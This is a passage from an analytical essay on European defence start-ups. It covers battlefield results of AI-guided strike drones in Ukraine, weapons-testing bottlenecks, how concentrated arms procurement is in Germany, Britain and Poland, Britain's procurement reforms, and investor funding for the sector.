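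The best independent account is DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), for which a reporter joined a crew near Pokrovsk. The drone's motor failed to start on the first attempt. It then took off, but the crew aborted the mission because cloud made navigation difficult. On the next mission, after the reporter had left, the crew hit a truck, and they later showed DW the video. The soldiers called the HX-2 fast and hard to shoot down but vulnerable to electronic warfare, and said its software could not tell whether a target was already destroyed. They also said the HF-1 had improved after their feedback and now hit more than half its targets in the area. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a sergeant who seems to be the man who had complained about the HF-1's price, wants to keep using the HX-2.

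Later reports are more favourable but harder to check. In June 2026 WELT reported that the US Army had praised the HX-2's performance under heavy jamming at an exercise in Lithuania, where an American reconnaissance drone could not work properly (cited in InternetUA, *Досвід війни в Україні допоміг німецьким виробникам дронів обійти США*, 2026). In October an industry source said that Ukrainians had flown thousands of missions with the HX-2 in a year and that demand was growing (Rozouvan, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, 2026). The source spoke of "our end-users", so he or she probably works for Helsing or a partner. In the DW article, published in July, Helsing had said that too few HX-2s had flown at the front to judge their performance, which is hard to reconcile with the source's claim unless most of the missions came later. Helsing did not answer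 DW's question about the current hit rate, which is still unknown.

Germany has bought the drone anyway, along with STARK's Virtus. The Virtus missed on all four strike attempts in trials with British and German forces in October 2025, but by December Germany's top general was citing hit probabilities above 90%, according to DroneXL. Both drones passed live-fire trials in November 2026. According to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026), the procurement office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many hit, and neither drone has finished qualification.

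Benaich's essay on STARK overstates what Germany has agreed to buy. He describes a framework "worth up to €2.8 billion". But four months earlier, parliament's budget committee had capped each company's contract at €1 billion and required a new vote to exceed that, according to Security.Table's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). Reil, Helsing's co-chief executive, has called the industry a bubble and predicts that 80% of Europe's defence start-ups "probably won't make it", according to Bloomberg's *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025).

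Unlike Helsing, which began with software and moved into building its own drones, Auterion supplies software that helps other companies' drones lock onto targets despite jamming. It therefore avoids competing with Ukrainian factories on price. By the time of the Madrid summit, Auterion had more than 20 people in Ukraine and several contracts with the Pentagon, but was still stuck in negotiations in Germany, its home market. This account comes from Auterion's chief executive, however, and includes no hit rates to compare with Helsing's.

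### Why companies test in Ukraine

Start-ups go to Ukraine partly because they cannot test at home. In an August 2026 essay for Air Street Press, Benaich reports that one founder asked for a slot at WTD 91, Germany's large weapons range, and was offered the last quarter of 2029. DIANA, NATO's innovation accelerator, claims more than 200 test centres, but it offered a company developing navigation without satellites three sites that could support its flights. A few flights in Canada would have cost more than $120,000. A British site charged £7,000 to £9,000 a day, but its limits on distance, altitude or terrain would have made the results useless. A French firm had to fit satellite navigation to a drone designed to fly without it.

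Contracts are the other obstacle. Ministries want rigorous test data before they sign, but companies generally get access to a range only after signing a contract. The Virtus and the HX-2 had their live-fire trials at Meppen, where WTD 91 is based, less than nine months after parliament approved their contracts. The US Army has opened five ranges to companies without a contract and aims to have them testing within 30 days.

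Benaich wants Europe to pick a handful of well-equipped test ranges and publish what each can test, what it costs and when it is available. A case officer at each would assemble the permits. He also proposes a "campaign passport", a set of documents a company could reuse across countries, including its safety case, the record of the weapon's configuration and the environmental plan. Governments would still make their own export and safety decisions. Before a test, they would agree on what happens if the weapon passes, such as an order or a field trial.

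Benaich's informants are mostly unnamed founders who would benefit from easier testing, but Resilience Media also found that companies can rarely get airspace in Britain or Europe. The passport covers only paperwork that has not changed, a weakness Benaich does not address. One of the founders complains that any engineering change can reset the import and export forms. Companies that redesign their drones every few weeks would often find the passport out of date, unless governments also agreed which changes leave a safety case valid.

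Even with better test ranges, companies would still need to test in Ukraine. Canter points out that the soldier who fires the interceptor is freezing at three in the morning, on a fifth coffee, and has far less training than a test engineer who has slept and had breakfast.

### How far the lessons transfer

Sceptics regard the war in Ukraine as a special case. Neither side controls the air, so both use cheap drones for work that NATO would do with aircraft. Bronk argues that with air superiority over a contested area "even Europe on its own could devastate Russian forces in the field", and recommends buying more American missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometres. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has said nobody knows whether drones will still dominate in five years, according to The Trumpet's *Germany Buys Combat Drones*. Canter replies that NATO can no longer assume it will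 control the air.

The 2026 war with Iran is a useful test because Iran's opponents had far stronger air forces. American and Israeli attacks stripped Iran of conventional forces, but it kept launching scores of Shahed drones across the Middle East, according to CEPA, an American think-tank. Britain's Typhoon fighters carry missiles that cost $250,000 to $1 million each. A British ground-based system called Rapid Sentry reportedly shot down about 50 drones in northern Iraq in three weeks of March, roughly ten times as many as the RAF's fighters did. To protect its troops, the United States sent 10,000 interceptor drones that had been tested in Ukraine, according to InternetUA. Chatham House notes that Gulf states and the US military also called in Ukrainian specialists.

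The case for cheap air defence therefore holds well beyond Ukraine. The evidence from Iran gives less support to Benaich's claim about attack, because air power, much of it expensive, wrecked Iran's conventional forces.

Heavy weapons also remain useful in defence. The Modern War Institute, at the US military academy, published an argument that expensive missiles are wrong for $500 drones, but that armies should not choose all their air defences by price, because some threats are too dangerous to miss. Chatham House expects large platforms to remain important too. Benaich's comparison of a tank with a drone leaves out the drones that missed, and a drone cannot hold ground. Canter goes further and says a hundred cheap uncrewed boats could sink France's planned €10 billion aircraft carrier, but he cites no test of this.

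The doubts about AI guidance are stronger. Ukraine often stops 90% of the drones in a mass raid, but some of its cheapest defences need no AI. CEPA describes jammers that protect a whole city for a few million dollars, and gun crews who spend a few hundred dollars on each Shahed. Many interceptors still have human pilots, and Ukraine is making it possible for them to work from farther away, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Receive Twice as Many Interceptor Drones in 2026*. Zelensky's average success rate does not separate the software's contribution from the pilot's.

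AI guidance works some of the time. Interceptors with Alta Ares software began shooting down Shaheds in 2025, and Helsing says it knows of drones that found and hit their targets after losing the video link. But Canter says of his company's tests that "most of the time it doesn't hit". Ukraine's experience is good evidence for buying cheap weapons in bulk and changing them often, but weaker evidence for paying extra for autonomy. Armies could improve the evidence on autonomy by publishing hit rates under jamming with the AI switched on and off.

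## Why rearmament money goes to established arms makers, and what Benaich would change

A ministry that wants cheap weapons in bulk, and new versions every few months, has to sign contracts quickly with companies it has never dealt with. Air Street argues that most European ministries can't do this. In the summary of its late 2023 procurement study, Air Street Press called defence buying in much of Europe "fundamentally broken". It blamed systems designed for buying hardware in peacetime, governments that saw defence as an easy place to save money, and a few incumbents that had captured the process.

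For the study, Air Street analysed British government purchasing data and interviewed former officers and officials, investors, and executives at defence technology companies. It concluded that Britain's dependence on the primes had "only deepened" despite official assurances. It also described British schemes for start-ups as "innovation theater" because few led to orders. The summary gives no figures for either finding, and some of the people Air Street interviewed would gain from the reforms it wants.

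But British MPs had reached much the same verdict a few months earlier. After a six-month inquiry, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *It is broke — and it's time to fix it* (2023) called the system "highly bureaucratic, overly stratified, far too ponderous". The committee also heard that Britain buys well in an emergency if the product already exists, as it did for Afghanistan. So the ministry can move quickly when it has reason to set aside its normal process.

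### How procurement shuts out a new company

A start-up with a working drone but no military customers must first qualify to bid. Benaich says European tenders often require three years of past revenue with the ministry. He calls this a catch-22 because a company can't earn that revenue without winning a contract. He doesn't say how many tenders have such a rule.

Security clearance is another obstacle for start-ups. In April 2026 a junior British defence minister, Louise Sandher-Jones, told Parliament that companies usually don't need clearance to bid. If a company does need access to sensitive information, the ministry's project team must start the vetting, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). A start-up without a project therefore has trouble getting cleared in advance. Start-ups face a similar problem when working under a prime contractor. The Ministry of Defence's *ISN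 2026 03 Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified MOD Programmes* (2026) requires a prime that wants to share SECRET work with another British firm to consult the ministry before even preliminary talks, and to make sure that the firm's premises have clearance.

If the start-up gets through and wins a pilot contract, the contract will probably be small, enough to pay for a prototype but not a production line. Thirteen British companies received contracts of up to £4 million each in May 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Government backing future British 'defence unicorns' as new contracts awarded*. In July three developers of cheap interceptors shared £3.16 million, according to the ministry's *UK leads Europe with contracts for low-cost air defence systems*.

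*How To Start a Defence Tech Startup in the UK* (Hussain, 2026) describes a typical case in which soldiers like a start-up's prototype, but the company then hears nothing from the British defence ministry for a year and a half. Ruh Hussain used to work on the buying side at the ministry and now invests in defence start-ups. Founders call the gap between a pilot and a production contract the "valley of death", because the company has to keep paying its engineers with no income from the product.

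Ordinary incentives explain much of what Air Street calls "capture". *Reforming European defence procurement to boost military innovation and startups* (2026), from the Brussels think-tank Bruegel, points out that a contract with a small company takes an official about as much work as one with a large company and buys much less. The large company also looks less likely to fail. An honest but overworked official will choose the prime, and opening another innovation centre won't change that. Bruegel therefore wants national parliaments to consider making ministries spend a minimum share with small and medium-sized firms. Benaich has also called for "mandated non-prime spending".

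### Orders, factories and dividends

Even the established arms makers have not turned the new money into many more weapons. According to Air Street Press' *Europe woke up from its security slumber at Munich in 2025* (2026), the six-month average of German domestic defence orders roughly doubled between 2025 and early 2026, while domestic sales rose by about 25% and production barely increased. Germany plans to raise procurement and maintenance spending from about €32 billion in 2024 to around €100 billion by 2029.

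Air Street partly blames how primes use their cash. In 2025 European primes returned $5 billion to shareholders by paying dividends and buying back their own shares. Air Street thinks they should have put more into research and production, and says Europe can't complain about a sluggish industry "while rewarding it for behaving like a bond".

In a good reply in the comments under the essay, a reader argued that short contracts, uncertain volumes and the chance that the next government will change its mind make it irrational to build a large factory. On this view, buybacks are a sign that boards don't expect today's urgency to outlast the next election. The reader proposes long contracts with guaranteed volumes.

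Air Street already accepts much of this. In its essay, it traces the industry's caution to decades of stop-start orders and asks for "contracts long enough to justify expansion". The remaining dispute is whether the payouts cause the shortage or result from it. The $5 billion figure doesn't settle this, because Air Street doesn't compare it with what the same companies spent on factories and research. It is also only a little over 1% of the €380–400 billion that European NATO members spend on defence in a year. Germany's experience supports the objection, since Rheinmetall has been expanding with the help of advance payments and fast-tracked approvals. A year is also too short to judge, because a factory that a company decided to build in 2025 would rarely be producing much by early 2026.

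Long purchase guarantees suit shells and missiles better than drones. If jamming can make a drone obsolete in six months, a ten-year order for one design would leave an army with useless aircraft. A ministry could instead guarantee how much it will spend on drones each year and let companies compete to supply the current design.

### How concentrated the spending is

Bruegel's brief, published in March 2026, supplies the numbers that are missing from Air Street's summary. It uses the Kiel Military Procurement Tracker, a database of government orders, and adds up what each main contractor won from 2020 to 2025. The ten largest contractors took between 67% and 90% of the total in Germany, Poland and Britain, by Bruegel's account. Its own table of orders gives a slightly lower range:

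| Country | Total orders, 2020–2025 | Share of the ten largest contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €256 billion | 66% |
| Britain | €83 billion | 77% |
| Poland | €73 billion | 84% |
| United States | $2,970 billion | 36% |

The comparison with the US is weaker evidence against Europe than it seems. As Bruegel acknowledges, the US market is far larger, so it has room for more big suppliers. In a country the size of Poland, a few orders for aircraft or tanks can decide the result. The tracker also records only the main contractor, so it leaves out start-ups that supply software to that contractor.

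The German figure also needs correcting because the country's top ten contractors include three state-owned companies that manage the army's clothing, run its computers and repair its vehicles. The clothing company is the largest contractor, with €34 billion, and the three together account for €67 billion. Without them, the other seven hold about 54% of German orders. That is still a lot for seven companies, but orders for uniforms and vehicle repairs are weak evidence of whether primes keep start-ups out of the weapons market.

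The small number of start-ups that won any contracts is better evidence. Bruegel found only two on the three countries' contractor lists up to 2024. Britain paid the American company Anduril £17 million to explore the use of its command software, and Germany ordered four armoured vehicles from the Dutch firm Defenture. But in 2025 the German drone makers Quantum Systems, Helsing and STARK all won significant orders, and in February 2026 STARK and Helsing won German strike drone contracts ahead of Rheinmetall. The government later added Rheinmetall to the programme, according to *Europe's defense startups are losing the rearmament race* (Soler and Schaefer, 2026).

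These orders have not changed the overall pattern in Germany. Soler and Schaefer cite a Kiel Institute study which found that innovative suppliers' share of German arms purchases fell from 21% before the invasion of Ukraine to 9% in 2025. Using Bruegel's order totals, that is about €6.5 billion of €31 billion in 2020 and about €6.8 billion of €75 billion in 2025. If the two sets of figures are comparable, almost none of the extra €44 billion a year went to innovative suppliers.

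Emil Archambault of the German Council on Foreign Relations thinks this share can mislead. After decades of underinvestment, Germany has to replace fighter aircraft, tanks and cruise missiles, which start-ups rarely make. He also warns against copying Ukraine, where brigades order weapons directly from an online marketplace and units a few kilometres apart may have completely different equipment. NATO armies need weapons that work together. Guntram Wolff, a Bruegel fellow who specialises in defence markets, accepts the need to restock but calls it "a big strategic mistake" not to invest in anything new as well. The flat €6.8 billion supports Wolff, because Germany did not have to freeze that amount in order to restock.

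France's experience weakens the claim that Europe as a whole can't shift spending away from established arms makers. According to its defence ministry, small and mid-sized companies' share of spending rose from 14% in 2022 to 25% in 2024, after reforms that simplified purchasing. Germany's figure fell. Many of the French companies aren't start-ups, but France has also ordered 1,000 drones from the start-up Harmattan AI.

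The United States offers the best evidence on which reforms work. In 2018 the US Air Force began holding "open topic" contests in a research programme for small companies, which let them propose their own solutions to a military problem. Until then it had specified what it wanted, and companies bid to supply it. Economists cited by Bruegel found that winning an open contest increased a company's later sales to the Pentagon, its patents and its venture funding, while winning a conventional contest had no significant effect on its sales. If that holds in Europe, a ministry gains more by letting companies suggest what it should buy than by giving more small grants for things it has already specified.

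Bruegel also favours framework contracts with several suppliers, who compete for each order. American small businesses that entered such frameworks later increased their sales much more than those in single-supplier contracts, though Bruegel warns that this does not prove the frameworks caused the difference. Stronger companies may be more likely to get in.

### What Air Street asked of Britain, and what it got

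Britain is the only country where Air Street put its demands to a government and set a deadline. In its 2024 submission to the Strategic Defence Review, it asked the Ministry of Defence to treat AI as an organising principle of warfare, to admit venture-backed companies on equal terms with traditional suppliers, and to reform procurement so that the forces could get equipment "at software speed". It also proposed separate timetables for different kinds of purchase, permanent spare capacity in munitions factories, and having the ministry hold security clearances on behalf of start-ups.

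Air Street Press' *Britain’s Defence Strategy* (2025), published on the day of the review, praises much of it. The government would create UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), an agency with at least £400 million of protected funding, and spend 10% of the equipment budget on new technology. It would sign contracts for novel equipment in as little as three months, set up an advisory group of investors, and reform clearance rules by April 2026. Air Street presents several of these measures as echoes of its submission, but MPs had also been demanding faster buying, so the overlap doesn't prove influence. The essay also cites Delian as an example of the kind of company the review calls for, but doesn't mention that Air Street is an investor.

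Air Street then named five results it wanted by mid-2026, calling them "the minimum conditions for credibility". By December 2026 the government had met one on paper, made partial progress on two and fallen short on the other two.

It achieved the 10% floor for new technology, with public reporting. In *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), the Ministry of Defence allots £2.1 billion to novel technology in 2026–27, or 12% of equipment procurement, rising to £3.2 billion and 16% by 2029–30. It breaks the money down by category and promises Parliament annual updates on the plan from 2027. However, the largest category in the first year is "Other", at £910 million. Without it, the named technologies come to about 7% of equipment procurement. The floor also applies whoever makes the technology, so BAE Systems could win all the money. Air Street had wanted a law reserving the 10% for start-ups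 and other companies that aren't prime contractors.

The Defence AI Investment Fund differs from the fund Air Street wanted. Air Street complained that Britain had no public fund to take long-term equity risk, and wanted "venture-scale cheque sizes". The ministry gave £100 million over four years to Taskforce RAID, a team that reports to the head of the armed forces and develops AI in sprints of six to nine months. The taskforce's money pays for military projects, such as drone swarms and automated planning.

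Computing capacity for defence has a budget but is arriving late. The ministry calls computing power "a critical limiting factor" and allots £100 million to Project FRONTIER (its programme for advanced AI) and related work. It planned to have a first usable version of a cloud for SECRET data later in 2026, after Air Street's deadline. In December the start-up Doubleword won £2 million to lower the cost of running AI models on British infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026).

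UKDI has its £400 million a year and a team that buys commercial technology for urgent problems, but it is not independent. It operates under the National Armaments Director, who runs the ministry's main buying organisation. Air Street had feared that an insider in that job would pull reforms "back into old habits". The government partly met this objection by appointing an outsider, Rupert Pearce, a former chief executive of the satellite company Inmarsat. Independence also has a drawback, because an agency outside the main buying organisation can run trials freely but has less power to turn a successful trial into a large order. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had this problem. American government auditors found that it attracted many start-ups but had limited success in spreading their products across the forces.

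Evidence from 2026 suggests that the old system for security clearances was still in place. In April, when the promised reform was due, Sandher-Jones answered that project teams still started vetting case by case. In October, Hussain still listed clearance among the problems that can cause a start-up to fail after it wins a contract. Two regional programmes may help. According to Fox and Lion's *UK Defence Footprint 2026* (2026), one will give small Welsh companies wider access to military sites where they can do classified work, and the other will build a secure research hub in Northern Ireland.

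Since April 2026 the ministry has also matched its buying process to the type of purchase, much as Air Street proposed, and more than 300 new procurements have used one of its new commercial routes. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* calls UKDI and the 10% target substantial, but finds that Britain still has no buying process that can deliver AI as fast as operations require.

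Small companies have so far received little of the money. The ministry spent £1.3 billion directly with them in 2025–26, just under 4% of the £34.1 billion it spent with British industry. *Unlocking SME Potential In Defence* (2026), published by Babcock, itself a prime contractor, gives a similar share. In January 2026 the ministry set up an office to "reverse the decline in SME spend", a phrase that supports Air Street's 2023 finding. It has promised to raise direct spending with small companies by 50% by 2028, which would bring the total to only about £2 billion a year.

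### Who will fund the start-ups, and who will buy them

Investors have moved much faster than ministries. European defence technology companies raised €1.2 billion in 2024 and €2.5 billion in 2025, according to a sponsored article in Sifted (2026). Hussain puts funding in the first nine months of 2026 at $7.4 billion, almost three times the total for all of 2025. The German Marshall Fund's *Snapshot* gives a much higher total for 2025, nearly $9 billion, presumably because it counts more kinds of company. If the $7.4 billion includes Helsing's and STARK's rounds from the summer of 2026, they make up about a third of it, so a few companies account for much of the boom.

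American investors supplied just over a third of GMF's 2025 total, about $3 billion. Europeans and others provided most of the money, but American firms led STARK's round and American banks were among the main backers of Helsing's. European public funds invest smaller sums. The first defence investment by Britain's National Wealth Fund was £25 million, a small fraction of what STARK raised in one round. Business Quarter's *Britain launches new defence financing strategy* (2026) reports that the British government published a strategy on December 1, 2026 to connect financial institutions with defence companies. GMF's *Snapshot* counts eight US government contracts for Europe's five leading defence start-ups, so they depend on America for customers as well as capital.

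Investors eventually need to sell their shares. Benaich expects a model like biotechnology's, in which small companies take the early risks and primes buy the successful ones to expand production. He thinks a few start-ups, including Delian, could grow into something like primes themselves. The Accel partner Jonathan Turner expects few takeovers soon. One reason is that governments can block foreign buyers, and a start-up with only one permitted buyer can't expect a high price. According to Air Street Press, the aerospace company Safran bought the French AI company Preligens only after the French government had said it would block a foreign buyer.

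Air Street replied to Turner that takeovers are part of the solution, but that primes won't pay for them while weak competition lets them spend on dividends instead. Drug companies buy biotech start-ups because their own patents expire and they need new products by a known date, whereas a prime with a thirty-year contract to build and maintain a submarine has no such deadline. Primes can also build their own version of a start-up's product, as Rheinmetall has done with strike drones.

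Benaich wants ministries to reserve part of their spending for companies that aren't primes, but he also expects primes to buy those companies. Once a prime had bought a start-up, the start-up's sales would no longer count towards the reserved share, and the ministry would have a reason to order from another company. The rule would therefore help start-ups win orders but make them less valuable to primes. Letting an acquired company keep counting towards the share for a few years would reduce this conflict, though primes could then use takeovers to get around the rule.

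Without many takeovers, investors depend on orders. They have been funding start-ups in the hope that orders will follow, but orders have not kept up. Hussain writes that most of the founders he meets are still waiting for their first real contract, even though more money is available to start-ups than at any other point in his career. RUSI's *Private Capital in UK Defence* finds that government spending will remain the main driver of growth, however much private capital arrives. Wolff thinks a start-up that can show orders are on the way raises money fairly easily.

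Helsing's Torsten Reil says 80% of Europe's defence start-ups will probably fail. If he is right, investors will bear most of the financial loss, but an army could lose its supplier mid-contract. Bruegel recommends frameworks with several suppliers, partly so that an attack on one factory doesn't cut off supply. These frameworks would also protect an army whose drone maker goes bankrupt.
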